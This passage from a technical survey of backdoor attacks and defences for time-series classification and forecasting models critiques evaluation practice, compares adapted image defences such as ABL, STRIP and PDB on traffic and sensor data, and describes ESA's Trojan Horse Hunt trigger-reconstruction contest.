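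Researchers also do not always use the training and test splits that the archives supply. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* replaces them with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. This is reasonable because many of the datasets are small and have unusual splits, but the results are not directly comparable with those from the standard split. A dataset's name is also not enough to identify the data. The two versions of UWave, for example, come from different collections, the UEA archive and one called the MTS archive.

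A dataset good for comparing classifiers may also be unsuitable for a particular defence. Neural Cleanse compares the triggers it reconstructs for different labels, so it has little to compare when there are only two. Huang and colleagues therefore used it only on datasets with more than three classes. They also loosened its thresholds because they found time-series triggers hard to reconstruct. The TSBA experiments include Neural Cleanse results for all 13 datasets, eight of which have two classes. A table listing both papers under "Neural Cleanse" would hide these differences.

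Forecasting has its own standard datasets, including PEMS03 for road traffic, Weather, and ETTm1 for electricity transformers, but these also don't specify which attack or defence to use. Nguyen and colleagues came closest to a shared protocol by reusing BackTime's 12-step windows and poisoning rates, though they replaced one of its three forecasting models. Under the BackTime attack on PEMS03, their undefended models averaged a clean error of 17.61 and a target error of 14.20. The figures given earlier for Lin and colleagues' poisoned FEDformer were 16.34 and 14.05. These figures cover different models, so they shouldn't be expected to match exactly, but they are close enough to suggest that both groups were testing much the same attack.

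### One alteration reaches many windows

In forecasting, even the poisoning rate is hard to define. Take the overlapping 24-step windows described earlier, and suppose an attacker alters a stretch of m steps. The first window to touch the stretch ends on the stretch's first step, and the last one begins on its final step. Counting all the starting points in between gives:

windows touched = 24 + m − 1

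BackTime's trigger and target pattern together cover 11 steps, so each alteration touches 34 windows. The attacker wants the model to learn from the one window where the trigger fills the last four steps of the past and the target pattern fills the first seven steps of the future. The other 33 contain only part of the altered stretch or divide past from future in the wrong place. A tester has to decide which of the 34 windows count as poisoned before scoring a defence that filters windows.

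Two papers could both report a poisoning rate of 3% but differ widely in how many windows contain altered values, because the rate depends on what researchers count. If an attacker alters 3% of the time steps, in separate stretches of 11, about 9% of 24-step windows contain an altered value. Nguyen and colleagues' formal description instead applies the 3% to the points where target patterns begin. If these points were evenly spaced, they would be about 33 steps apart, leaving only 22 unaltered steps between stretches, so every 24-step window would contain altered values.

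Longer forecasts increase the overlap. A window with 720 future steps, as in *BadTime*, is more than 720 steps long, so altering 11 steps would affect over 730 windows.

Most values in an affected window are still clean. If an attacker alters 30% of the channels for 11 steps, a 24-step window that contains all 11 has about 14% of its values altered (0.30 × 11/24). A defence that gives the window a single score mixes these with the other 86%. Nguyen and colleagues measured how far windows lie from their neighbours in the Weather data and found a sharp difference between poisoned and clean channels. Tampering may therefore be easier to detect in single channels than in the window as a whole.

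Continuous outputs cause further problems. ABL and similar defences rely on the model's error on poisoned examples being unusually low early in training, but when Nguyen and colleagues trained FEDformer on Weather, the errors on poisoned and clean windows became similar within the first few rounds. Forecasting errors are also in the units of the data, so an error of 15 on a traffic dataset has no direct equivalent in a weather dataset. Researchers must rescale the errors before averaging over datasets, and their choice of scale affects how much each dataset counts towards the average.

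### Small test sets

Some of the archive datasets are tiny. KickvsPunch, used in the TSBA experiments, has 16 training series and 10 test series in its original split, so a poisoning rate of 10% means altering one or two series. BirdChicken has 20 training series and 20 test series.

With few test series, ASR becomes a very coarse measure. If a test has 14 triggered series, each one moves ASR by 1/14, or about 7 points. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies because of the particular series in the test, is:

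SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the underlying ASR as a fraction and n is the number of triggered series. With 14 triggered series and an ASR near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/14) = 0.134, or about 13 points. Two defences with ASRs of 43% and 57% differ by only two series, which could easily be chance. With 1,400 triggered series, the standard error would be 1.3 points.

Some published tests are very small. Dong and colleagues report attack success rates for the two-class Coffee dataset that are all multiples of 1/13, so there must have been 13 triggered series. Their results for BirdChicken move in steps of 10 percentage points.

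These two datasets provide half of the evidence for the TrojanTime paper's defence. The defence runs a set of series through the backdoored model and picks out the 5% that produce the strongest response in the model's later layers. It then trains the model to get these wrong while training normally on the rest. The table gives averages over two models and three kinds of trigger.

| Dataset | ASR before and after defence | Clean accuracy before and after defence |
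|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 | 74.9%, 15.1% | 93.6%, 93.1% |
| TwoPatterns | 48.6%, 2.5% | 86.1%, 93.6% |
| Coffee | 76.9%, 29.5% | 83.9%, 54.2% |
| BirdChicken | 93.3%, 53.3% | 70.8%, 70.0% |

The defence did well on ECG5000 and TwoPatterns. Dong and colleagues attribute some of the failures to training sets of about 20 series, which contain very few triggered examples to unlearn (5% of 20 is one series). On Coffee, two of the six defended models had an ASR of 0% and a clean accuracy of 46.4%, which is what a model would score by giving every series the non-target label.

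This defence also does not match the attack, because it needs a dataset that contains triggered series, while the attacker in *TrojanTime* changes the finished model and leaves none in the owner's data. The results apply to an owner who has such series, but it is not obvious where an owner would get them.

Training the same model twice can give different results, so larger test sets would not remove all the uncertainty. The paper's main results and its ablation study, which removes parts of the attack one at a time, both include the full attack on LSTMFCN, apparently with the same trigger. On ECG5000, which has 4,500 test series, the ASR is 72.1% in one and 99.9% in the other. On Coffee, the two clean accuracies are 100.0% and 46.4%. Two defences tested on different models from this pair could therefore face backdoors of very different strength. The standard error above treats the model as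 fixed, so it doesn't include this variation, which only repeated training runs would reveal.

Some of the attacked models are unsuitable for testing defences. On TwoPatterns, the MACNN classifier's accuracy fell from 100.0% to 25.9% after the attack, with an ASR of 100%, and all five triggers gave identical figures. The model had probably learned to give the attacker's label to everything. An owner would notice this at once, so there is no hidden behaviour for a defence to remove.

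### Architectures and trigger sizes

Time-series researchers use many model designs, and an attack can work on one and fail on another. Huang and colleagues replaced a segment of each UWave series with random noise as a simple trigger. With random target labels, the ASR was 98.9% on a convolutional network and 15.9% on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. They found that their recurrent models responded more to slow changes in the signal, while the convolutional and self-attention models responded more to faster ones. A defence tested only on the LSTM could appear to stop an attack that rarely succeeded on that model even without a defence.

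Testers also need to limit how much a trigger may change the signal, because larger changes tend to be more effective. On the gait data, Chathoth and Lee raised the ASR of a fixed disturbance from 39% to 84% by making it five times as large. Since few people can judge a plotted signal by eye, a benchmark for time series would need a numerical limit.

The attack papers have no common limit on how much a trigger may change the data. TSBA may change a value by up to 10% of the series' range, and its average change was 2.1%. Chathoth and Lee set no fixed maximum but penalise large changes during training. They report an average change relative to the original readings, which was 12% for gait and 26% for UCI HAR. The two papers' percentages have different denominators, so comparing them does not show which trigger would be harder to notice.

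### Wearables, EEG and other sensors

Much of the sensor data in these studies comes from the archives. Huang and colleagues used, among others, EEG recordings of brain activity (Eye), smartwatch data from racket sports, and accelerometer data for four activities (Epilepsy). The table shows how Fine-Pruning performed against FreqBack on these datasets and UWave, averaged over five models, with a single target label.

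| Dataset | Test series | ASR before and after defence | Clean accuracy before and after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 80 | 98.7%, 94.8% | 96.0%, 88.5% |
| RacketSports | 61 | 99.6%, 91.6% | 86.2%, 72.1% |
| Epilepsy | 55 | 99.5%, 66.7% | 94.2%, 78.9% |
| UWave | 88 | 97.1%, 59.0% | 77.5%, 51.1% |

The fall in ASR ranges from 4 points on Eye to 38 on UWave, so a paper that used only one of these datasets could give a very different impression of the defence. Accuracy also fell most on the datasets where ASR fell most, so general damage to the model may account for part of the effect. Eye, the EEG dataset, has no Neural Cleanse result because it has only two classes.

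Chathoth and Lee used much larger sensor datasets. Their gait data contain 74,142 samples from 118 people, and the 20 people in the test set do not appear in the training set. Splitting by person is sensible for a sensor benchmark because a device's maker cannot collect training data from every future user.

They tested defences on only a small part of their data. They tried activation clustering and pruning only on UCI HAR, and adversarial training only on gait data, so the result for adversarial training cannot be compared fairly with the other two. For adversarial training, they retrained the classifier on triggered examples, which it then mostly classified correctly. When the attacker trained a new trigger generator against the updated classifier, ASR returned to 87%. None of these results can serve as a baseline for removing a backdoor, since this attack does not implant one.

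For industrial equipment, the closest comparison is in forecasting, where Nguyen and colleagues tested defences on the electrical transformer readings in ETTm1. None of the four classification attacks in the first table was tested on radar, so a radar researcher with a new defence would have no precedent from these papers for choosing the attack, the poisoning rate or the comparison methods.

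## Using image defences as baselines for time series

When a defence adapted from image research fails on time series, its idea may not suit the data, or the adaptation may be poor. Beating a poorly adapted defence is therefore only weak evidence that a new defence is effective.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the widest test of adapted defences discussed here, modifying 13 classification defences to work on forecasting models. They describe each modification and give results for each model, so readers can often see what caused a failure.

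### Choosing which defences to adapt

Nguyen and colleagues used two criteria to choose defences. The set had to be representative, with both classic methods, such as Fine-Pruning and ABL, and recent ones that had worked well on images. Each method also had to be feasible to adapt. They left out methods that must go through every possible label, such as Activation Clustering, because a forecast has no labels. They also left out methods that use self-supervised or semi-supervised training, because current versions of such training for time series depend on the model's design.

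Whether a defence can be adapted to forecasting is partly a matter of judgement, so a method's absence from the 13 doesn't show that it cannot work on forecasts. Spectral Signatures works class by class, as Activation Clustering does, but Nguyen and colleagues kept it by creating artificial classes. They could perhaps have done the same for Activation Clustering. Kotowski and colleagues found a way to adapt Neural Cleanse, which is not among the 13 either.

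For their benchmark of images, text and audio, Yu and colleagues looked for methods that in theory work on any kind of data. A method could qualify by relying on a general principle (STRIP measures randomness), using a common technique such as fine-tuning, or exploiting a general property of backdoored models, such as sensitivity to small changes. This is a reasonable way to pick candidates, but their audio results show that such methods can still fail.

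Nguyen and colleagues used three datasets: PEMS03 (358 channels), Weather (21) and ETTm1 (7). They trained three forecasting models, FEDformer, TimesNet and SimpleTM, on each. Their four attacks differ mainly in the trigger:

- Random uses one fixed random trigger.
- Manhattan finds stretches of real data that resemble the target pattern and uses the values just before them.
- FreqBack-TSF, adapted from the classification attack FreqBack, learns one trigger for all inputs.
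- BackTime generates a different trigger for each input.

### What each adaptation changes

Nguyen and colleagues tried to change the image defences as little as possible. They started from the BackdoorBench code where it existed, and replaced accuracy with mean absolute error and the classification loss with a forecasting loss. Some defences needed further changes.

In its original form, **Spectral Signatures** examines one class at a time. It takes the model's internal representation of each training example, finds the direction in which these representations vary most, and removes the examples that lie furthest along it. This can work because the attacker's target class contains a minority of poisoned examples that share an unusual feature.

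Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classes with 5, 10 or 20 groups of similar representations, which they found using the k-means algorithm. The adapted version still assumes that poisoned examples have unusual representations inside the model, but they are no longer guaranteed to be a minority within a single group. If k-means puts most of them in a group of their own, they look normal for that group. If it scatters them, each group may hold too few to show a pattern.

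**TED** (2024) records, across the model's layers, how close an example is to other examples of the class the model finally predicts. A triggered input may start out near its true class and move to the attacker's class only in later layers. The adapted version replaced classes with k-means groups. The attacker never chose a target group, so a triggered input may not make such a move. Because of memory limits, the adapted version also used only 5 layers of FEDformer and TimesNet, compared with 20 of SimpleTM, so its record of an input's path through those two models was much coarser.

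Adapting **ABL** to time series required only a different loss. The method still relies on the model learning poisoned examples unusually early, which may not happen with overlapping windows that contain only part of an alteration.

Fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning work mostly as they do on images. Fine-tuning trains the backdoored model further on clean data. Fine-Pruning first removes the least active units, 1% or 5% at a time, until the forecasting error rises too far. Both use a trusted clean subset of 5% of the training windows, about 785 on PEMS03.

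Meeting that requirement can mean verifying much more than 5% of the series. If the defender picks windows at random, each time step has a 0.95²⁴ (about 29%) chance of appearing in none of them, so the defender would have to verify about 71% of the series. An unbroken stretch of clean data would need far less checking, but it would cover fewer traffic conditions.

**PDB** (2024) has the defender plant a second backdoor. During training, the defender adds a known trigger to some inputs and changes their labels by a reversible rule. At inference, the defender adds this trigger to every input so that the defender's backdoor overrides the attacker's, then reverses the rule on the output. For forecasting, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the label rule with a small constant added to the future values.

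They also told PDB the length of the attacker's trigger, which they call an unrealistic assumption, and report that it does much worse without this information. One possible reason is that a defensive trigger of the right length overwrites the attacker's trigger. If so, PDB's success may come more from erasing recent readings than from the second backdoor. A simple test would be to overwrite the same readings without planting a second backdoor.

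**STRIP** originally blends an input with other images and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. The adapted version blends each test window with 100 clean windows and measures how much the forecasts vary, averaged over all channels and future steps. It keeps the assumption that a trigger overrides the rest of the input, but a forecast, unlike a discrete label, shifts slightly with almost any change to the input.

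The averaging also weakens the signal. The attacker controls 30% of the channels for 7 of the 12 future steps, so only 17.5% of the forecast values should follow the target pattern. The adapted STRIP draws on a pool of 10,000 clean windows, while PEMS03 has only about 15,700 training windows.

The table describes the other six defences.

| Defence | What the original does | Main change for forecasting |
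|---|---|---|
| TED++ (2025) | Extends TED by checking whether an example stays close to its class in each layer | k-means groups replace classes |
| ESTI (2025) | Splits the training data by loss and isolates the suspect part with a separate "trap" model | Forecasting loss for each window replaces classification loss |
| NAD (2021) | Fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention | Forecasting loss and a wider range of settings |
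| IMS (2025) | Searches for input changes that activate the backdoor and learns which parts of the model to prune | Distance between forecasts replaces agreement between labels |
| TeCo (2023) | Corrupts an input in several ways and flags it if the model resists some corruptions much better than others | Noise, gaps, shuffling and smoothing replace image corruptions |
| IBD-PSC (2024) | Amplifies the model's later layers and flags inputs whose output stays unusually stable | Distance between forecasts replaces a change of label |

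### Results on the traffic data

The table gives results on PEMS03, averaged over the three forecasting models. Each cell shows clean error followed by target error. A good defence keeps clean error low and raises target error.

| Defence | Approach | Random attack | BackTime attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undefended model | 17.6 / 17.8 | 17.6 / 14.2 |
| Spectral Signatures | Filters windows | 18.4 / 18.4 | 18.7 / 15.2 |
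| TED | Filters windows | 18.4 / 20.1 | 18.6 / 14.0 |
| TED++ | Filters windows | 19.2 / 19.2 | 18.6 / 14.5 |
| ABL | Uses training loss | 19.6 / 19.1 | 18.8 / 14.5 |
| ESTI | Uses training loss | 19.9 / 17.2 | 19.2 / 15.9 |
| IMS | Searches for the trigger | 19.2 / 17.7 | 18.4 / 14.4 |
| Fine-tuning | Retrains on clean data | 19.0 / 30.9 | 18.9 / 18.2 |
| Fine-Pruning | Prunes and retrains | 19.0 / 31.6 | 18.7 / 19.7 |
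| NAD | Retrains with a guide model | 18.8 / 26.8 | 18.6 / 18.2 |
| PDB | Plants a defensive backdoor | 18.6 / 54.7 | 19.0 / 22.4 |

Filtering, loss-based selection and IMS had little effect on the backdoor. Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD raised the target error by 51% to 78% against Random and by 28% to 39% against BackTime. PDB did best but raised the target error by only 58% against BackTime. All four partly effective methods need a trusted clean subset. PDB also ranks first among the adapted defences on FDER, a metric Nguyen and colleagues devised to combine the two errors.

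The averages hide large differences between models. Against Random, PDB raised SimpleTM's target error from 19.0 to 118.0, but FEDformer's only from 15.0 to 25.8. Fine-tuning did better on FEDformer (48.6) and worse on SimpleTM (23.9). On TimesNet, both defences raised the target error only from 19.4 to 20.3. The strongest baseline therefore depends on the forecasting model, and a paper that tested only SimpleTM would make PDB look very effective.

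Some defences also worsen performance when there is no attack. On unpoisoned PEMS03 data, PDB raised the clean error by 8%, ABL by 4% and ESTI by 1%.

### A mismatch in the undefended models

The undefended figures may not come from the same models that all the defences started with. In a separate test of how defences cope with shifted data, Nguyen and colleagues also report errors for undefended models under BackTime on PEMS03, before any shift. These errors differ from the undefended errors in the main results, but nearly match the main results for IMS. The cells again show clean error and target error.

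| Model | Undefended, main results | Undefended, shift test | After IMS, main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 16.09 / 10.76 | 16.69 / 13.58 | 16.68 / 13.57 |
| SimpleTM | 17.27 / 9.13 | 16.52 / 8.22 | 16.52 / 8.21 |
| TimesNet | 19.46 / 22.71 | 22.04 / 21.29 | 22.05 / 21.28 |

The most likely explanation is that IMS started from the backdoored models in the shift test and changed almost nothing. The paper does not say this, but such a close match in all six numbers is unlikely to be chance. If so, IMS caused neither the apparent benefit in the main results, a rise in FEDformer's target error, nor the apparent harm, a 13% rise in TimesNet's clean error.

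Other repair methods may have started from the same models. If fine-tuning did, it raised the average clean error by about 3%, not the 8% that the main results imply. Its effect on the target error would be almost the same, so the ranking of the defences would probably not change. But the adapted baselines may harm forecasts less than they appear to.

### Two explanations for the failures

Nguyen and colleagues give two main reasons why these defences work poorly on forecasts. The first is that an attack on only some of the channels gets diluted, as described earlier for defences that give each window a single score. Searching for a trigger across all channels has a similar problem, because the search includes many channels that contain no trigger.

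An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues supports this directly. Their own defence, TimeGuard, selects data channel by channel, and it stopped working when they made it select whole windows instead. If dilution is the main problem, filters should also do better when every channel is poisoned. Nguyen and colleagues tested that attack only against PDB and TimeGuard, so the prediction remains untested for filters.

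The second reason is that poisoned and clean windows soon have similar training losses, as in the FEDformer example. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this happens because the model predicts continuous values and because many overlapping windows contain part of an alteration.

This explanation fits the PEMS03 results better than it fits some of the others. On Weather with SimpleTM, ESTI raised the target error under FreqBack-TSF from 19.2 to 210.4, while the clean error rose only from 7.8 to 7.9. ABL raised the target error under Random from 18.9 to 35.3 on the same data and model, but lowered it from 13.4 to 11.6 with FEDformer. Training loss can therefore be a useful signal for defending some forecasters.

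### Detectors that score below chance

The three defences that flag inputs while the model is in use did little better than guessing. TeCo did best, with an average AUROC of 0.551 over the three datasets and two attacks (Random and BackTime).

These detectors are also slow. On PEMS03, forecasting 200 windows took 2.5 seconds without a detector, 9.9 with IBD-PSC, 38 with TeCo and 278 with STRIP. Nguyen and colleagues consider this impractical for live systems. However, even STRIP takes only about 1.4 seconds per window, and the traffic sensors report every five minutes, so poor detection is a bigger problem than slowness on this dataset.

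Some AUROCs are well below 0.5, the value expected from a method that finds no signal. Against the Random attack on Weather, STRIP had an average AUROC of 0.30, so it usually gave triggered inputs lower suspicion scores than clean ones. Reversing its scores would give 0.70. In the same test, IBD-PSC scored 0.047 with SimpleTM, which would become 0.953 if reversed.

Such reversals could occur because forecasts can change gradually. Both detectors flag inputs whose outputs stay stable when the input or the model changes. In classification, a strong trigger can keep the attacker's label on top despite these changes. A forecast has no top label, so if blending weakens the trigger, for example, the forecast may move partway from the attacker's pattern back to normal. Forecasts for triggered inputs could then vary more than those for clean ones.

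But a defender has to know in advance when to reverse the scores. With SimpleTM on Weather, STRIP scored 0.308 against Random and 0.737 against FreqBack-TSF, so reversing its scores would improve detection of Random but ruin detection of FreqBack-TSF. Against Random, IBD-PSC scored 0.047 with SimpleTM but 0.573 with TimesNet.

An owner could try to find the right direction by planting a random trigger in a copy of the model. As a rough check of this idea using the published scores, one can choose the direction that works against Random for each model and dataset, then apply it to the other three attacks. The table shows the average AUROC on those three attacks.

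| Detector | As published | Direction chosen with the Random attack |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The paper does not include this calculation, and the conclusions that follow are an interpretation of its scores. Reversal gives no general improvement for STRIP, so the apparent 0.70 is not evidence of a working detector. It is unknown whether another adaptation would do better.

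The adaptation probably explains part of IBD-PSC's poor performance. With SimpleTM on Weather, reversing the direction of its score raises its average over the three attacks to 0.71, so the score is informative there but the original rule applies it in the wrong direction. Most other combinations remain close to chance even after the reversal, so this correction would not make IBD-PSC a reliable detector in general.

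### Time-series classification

Image defences need less modification for time-series classification, because the task is still to choose between labels and each series is usually a separate example. The ECG5000 experiment described earlier is part of a study in which Jiang and colleagues compared Fine-Pruning, NAD and ABL with their own defence, End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning (E2ABL). They used three datasets, one architecture (ResNet-34) and three attacks (two versions of TimeTrojan and one of TSBA).

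E2ABL extends ABL by adding a second, smaller classifier to the early layers of the network. This classifier trains on all the data for two rounds, and the method then ranks examples by how quickly their loss fell:

Δℓ = Σ (Lᵢ − Lᵢ₋₁) / (i − 1)², for i = 2 to n

Here Lᵢ is an example's loss after round i. Early changes count most, and the most negative values belong to the examples whose loss falls fastest. The second classifier trains on the fastest 20% of examples and learns the backdoor, while the main classifier trains on the other 80%. The method also relabels the most suspicious 1% using the main classifier's predictions and adds them to that classifier's training data. It sorts the examples again after each round and discards the second classifier at the end.

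The table gives attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, both in per cent and averaged over the three attacks.

| Defence | ArabicDigits | ECG5000 | UWave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 / 75.0 | 91.0 / 90.9 | 92.6 / 83.0 |
| Fine-Pruning | 42.4 / 61.8 | 36.0 / 63.5 | 32.5 / 72.6 |
| NAD | 30.7 / 69.6 | 23.8 / 72.5 | 21.8 / 75.9 |
| ABL | 9.4 / 81.5 | 4.2 / 92.4 | 6.3 / 86.7 |
| E2ABL | 6.5 / 82.9 | 3.1 / 95.7 | 5.7 / 90.7 |
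| Trained without poison | – / 86.2 | – / 99.6 | – / 92.5 |

ABL is a strong baseline here, although it had little effect on the traffic forecasts. On average, E2ABL's ASR was only 1.6 points lower than ABL's, and its clean accuracy was 2.9 points higher. A comparison with Fine-Pruning alone would have made E2ABL's advantage look far larger.

ABL may have succeeded partly because some of the attacks were crude. One version of TimeTrojan lowered clean accuracy on ArabicDigits from 86.2% to 69.1%, which the model's owner would probably notice. TSBA reduced clean accuracy the least on all three datasets, and ABL was least effective against it, leaving an ASR of 24.1% on ArabicDigits.

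The Fine-Pruning results are harder to explain. Jiang and colleagues write that they pruned until clean accuracy fell below its lowest value without a defence. On ECG5000 that value is 86.4%, but the pruned models ended at about 63% to 64%. A large pruning step could have overshot the limit. Their description also doesn't mention retraining after pruning, which is part of the original method and usually restores some accuracy. Their results may therefore reflect this version of Fine-Pruning more than the method in general.

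Jiang and colleagues describe E2ABL as, to their knowledge, the first backdoor defence for time-series models. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that it does not explicitly use the order of events, and its ablation experiments use only images. It is therefore best seen as a strong general classification defence that works on time series. E2ABL is not among the 13 defences adapted to forecasting, where its relabelling step would need a substitute.

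### Audio and tabular data

Audio results help test the explanations from forecasting. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, each recording has one label and there are no overlapping forecasting windows, but ABL still failed, as described earlier. Forecasting may make ABL's task harder, but other causes, such as the model, the attack or the training settings, can evidently make it fail too.

STRIP also transferred poorly to audio without added noise. Yu and colleagues report its recall (the share of poisoned examples it catches) and its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned). The precision calculated from these two figures is between 9% and 10% for each of the four audio attacks. With a poisoning rate of 10%, flagging examples at random would be about as precise. Yu and colleagues nevertheless count STRIP among the methods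 that perform well on every kind of data.

The results were also unstable. Against the UltraSonic attack, STRIP's F1 score was 17% on normal data but 72% with noise added to the recordings. Plain fine-tuning did much better than ABL or STRIP on audio and partly worked on forecasts. It assumes little about what a trigger looks like, which may be why it transfers more easily.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) adapted three defences to tabular data and found Spectral Signatures the most effective. Each row in their data has a class and is either poisoned or clean, so Spectral Signatures can group rows by class, which it cannot do in forecasting. The result fits the view that k-means groups are a poor substitute for classes, though the forecasting study also used different models and attacks.

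Pleiter and colleagues also tested an attack tailored to evade Spectral Signatures. It bypassed the defence in most cases, so even the best baseline adapted from image defences can still be weak.

### What makes an adaptation fair

Nguyen and colleagues aimed for fairness by changing each method as little as possible. This keeps an adapted defence close to the original, but it can leave in a feature that makes no sense for the new data. Their results suggest that scoring whole windows is such a feature. A stronger comparison would include versions of ABL and Spectral Signatures that score each channel separately. Without them, it is hard to tell how much of TimeGuard's advantage comes from working by channel and how much from the rest of its design.

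Researchers can test an adapted defence on an easy case before drawing conclusions from a hard one. For a filter, the easy case could be a dataset with a large fixed trigger in every channel and no overlap between windows. If the adapted filter fails on this dataset, the code or the adaptation is probably at fault. If it fails only when the attacker uses fewer channels, dilution becomes a much better explanation. None of the studies discussed here reports such a check for its adapted defences.

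The defences should also be tested under equal conditions. Those that repair a finished model should start from the same backdoored model, and the paper should report that model's errors as the undefended result. Those that train a model from scratch should have similar training budgets. On PEMS03, Nguyen and colleagues report an average training time of 1,395 seconds for ABL and 2,134 seconds for an undefended model. ABL may have had fewer training rounds, which could have contributed to its higher clean error.

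Tuning can favour a baseline as well as handicap it. Nguyen and colleagues tried three numbers of groups for Spectral Signatures and kept the best one, but they do not say which score they used to choose it. A real defender has no triggered test inputs, so cannot choose settings by target error. Giving PDB the trigger length raises the same issue. This help makes a baseline harder to beat, but its score then overstates the protection an owner would get.

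Other researchers also need enough detail to repeat the adaptation. Jiang and colleagues give ABL's initial learning rate for both image datasets but not for any of the time-series datasets. ABL was their strongest baseline, and it depends on how quickly the model learns the poisoned examples, which a different learning rate could change.

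## Trivial baselines and the spacecraft telemetry competition

A trivial baseline can show whether adapted defences are all weak, which comparing them only with one another cannot. It has no settings to tune, so nobody can adapt it badly. The clearest example for time series is Trojan Horse Hunt, a contest that the European Space Agency (ESA) held on the data-science site Kaggle from May to August 2025. The organisers, Kotowski and colleagues, used the same backdoored models to score an all-zero answer, a baseline adapted from image research, and the entries of 217 teams.

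### The task

Spacecraft operators use forecasting models to predict telemetry, the readings that a craft sends to the ground. They have to retrain these models regularly as conditions change, and each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the data. The competition simulates a security check on an updated model before it goes into use, where the checker has the model but not the data used to update it.

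Entrants received 45 N-HiTS models, a design ESA is considering for operational use. Forty-four contained a backdoor, each with its own trigger, and one had no backdoor and served as a control. Entrants had to reconstruct the triggers, each a block of 75 time steps by 3 channels, or 225 numbers. Readings are ten minutes apart, so a trigger lasts 12.5 hours. The models take 400 past steps and forecast the next 400, which is almost three days.

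The backdoors in this contest repeat their own trigger. If X is a stretch of past readings, T the trigger, f_c the clean model and f_p the poisoned one, then:

f_p(X) ≈ f_c(X) when there is no trigger

f_p(X + T) ≈ f_c(X) + T when the trigger is present

An attacker who knew what a manoeuvre looks like in the telemetry could use such a backdoor to make the model predict that the manoeuvre will soon happen again. In the worst case, according to Kotowski and colleagues, the spacecraft would repeatedly enter safe mode, a protective state that interrupts its normal work.

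Entrants had a lot of help. They received 14 years of clean telemetry for the three channels (736,417 time steps), the clean model from which the organisers had made all 45 test models, and, after the first month, the code of the adapted baseline. They knew the size of the trigger, that it was added to the signal, and that the model would repeat it. The contest description also included a simple sine wave as an example trigger. Entrants did not know the shapes of the real triggers, the delay before the model responded, or how the organisers had poisoned the models.

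The organisers made each test model by training the clean model further, using the last 10% of the telemetry, which they cut into three equal segments. They left the first segment clean to preserve the model's normal behaviour and added the trigger to the second at regular intervals. They used the third, also with triggers, to check whether the backdoor worked. They stopped training once the model responded properly to the trigger, and confirmed that the clean model did not respond to it. They also discarded triggers that the model could not learn well, so the contest contains only backdoors that work.

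### The error measure

The score compares the true trigger y with an entrant's reconstruction ŷ, value by value:

NMAE_range = (1/N) · Σ min(|yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / R, 1)

N is 225, the number of values in a trigger. R is the range of the true trigger with zero included among its values, so it always covers the distance from zero to the largest value. If R is 0.10, the true value is 0.05 and the entrant's value is 0.03, that point has an error of 0.2. A perfect answer scores 0, and no point can have an error above 1, so one very wrong value cannot dominate the score.

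The added zero corrects a flaw in the original formula. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2025) announced the contest with a measure that divided by the range of the trigger's values alone, and described that range as always above zero. But one trigger has the value −0.05 at every point, so its range is zero. With the added zero, R becomes 0.05.

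The control's true trigger is zero everywhere, so the organisers set R to one billionth for it. Practically any nonzero value therefore gets the maximum error of 1.

A team's final score is its average error over 30 of the 45 triggers, including the control. The other 15 determined the public leaderboard scores, which teams could use to tune their methods. A team that reports a trigger in all three channels of the control adds 1/30, or 0.033, to its final score, which is a heavy penalty given that the winning score was 0.044.

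### The baseline adapted from Neural Cleanse

In place of the label-by-label search in Neural Cleanse, Kotowski and colleagues looked for a candidate trigger δ that minimises this loss:

L(δ) = −1.5 · L_div(δ) + 2 · L_track(δ) − 0.5 · ‖δ‖₂

L_div is the absolute difference between the poisoned model's forecasts with and without δ. The search objective subtracts this term, so the search favours triggers that change the forecast a lot.

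L_track is the absolute difference between the input containing δ and the forecast the model makes from it. The search penalises large differences, which favours triggers that the model copies into its forecast.

The last term, ‖δ‖₂, is the size of the candidate (the square root of the sum of its squared values). It also has a minus sign, so larger triggers score better. Kotowski and colleagues added it to keep the search from settling on an empty trigger. Neural Cleanse, by contrast, searches for the smallest change that works.

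Before the search, the method adds short spikes to each channel and keeps only the channels in which the model clearly responds. It then starts from an all-zero candidate, optimises each remaining channel separately for 200 rounds, and smooths the result. The method takes about 42 minutes to process all 45 models.

The loss may partly explain the baseline's weakness. Two of its three terms reward a bigger trigger or a bigger effect, and only the tracking term counteracts them. Kotowski and colleagues call the baseline's answer "outlying" and excluded it from the common scale they used to plot the other reconstructions, which suggests that many of its triggers were much too large.

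The tracking term also has a problem. With the true trigger, the input is X + T and the forecast is about f_c(X) + T. The two Ts cancel, leaving the ordinary difference between past readings and forecast. This difference is usually not zero, so the search can lower the term by moving away from the true trigger. Both points are inferences from the formula, and removing one term at a time would be a simple check.

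### How the winner found the triggers

The winning entrant, AmbrosM, used a loss that avoids this problem by subtracting the model's ordinary forecast first:

L(δ) = −‖f_p(X + δ) − f_p(X)‖ / (‖f_p(X + δ) − (f_p(X) + δ)‖^1.3 + 0.0001)

The numerator is the size of the model's response. The denominator measures how far that response is from an exact copy of δ, so it is close to its minimum at the true trigger. An empty candidate produces no response, so its loss is zero, the worst possible value.

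The method has five main steps:

1. Try 35 preset shapes, such as lines, steps, square waves and oscillations, in various combinations of channels and at five positions in the input, and keep the one with the lowest average loss.
2. Make small changes to this shape, such as stretching, shifting or tilting it, and keep those that lower the loss.
3. Refine the values by gradient descent, placing the candidate at many random positions in the clean telemetry.
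4. Replace the candidate with the model's response to it, f_p(X + δ) − f_p(X), and repeat.
5. Set a channel to zero if all its values are below 0.005.

Step 4 works because the backdoor repeats its trigger. If δ is the true trigger, the response is the same trigger, so the replacement changes nothing. If δ is only close, each replacement may bring it closer. The step needs no loss function, so flaws in the loss cannot affect it. It does need a good starting point, because an empty candidate, for example, also reproduces itself.

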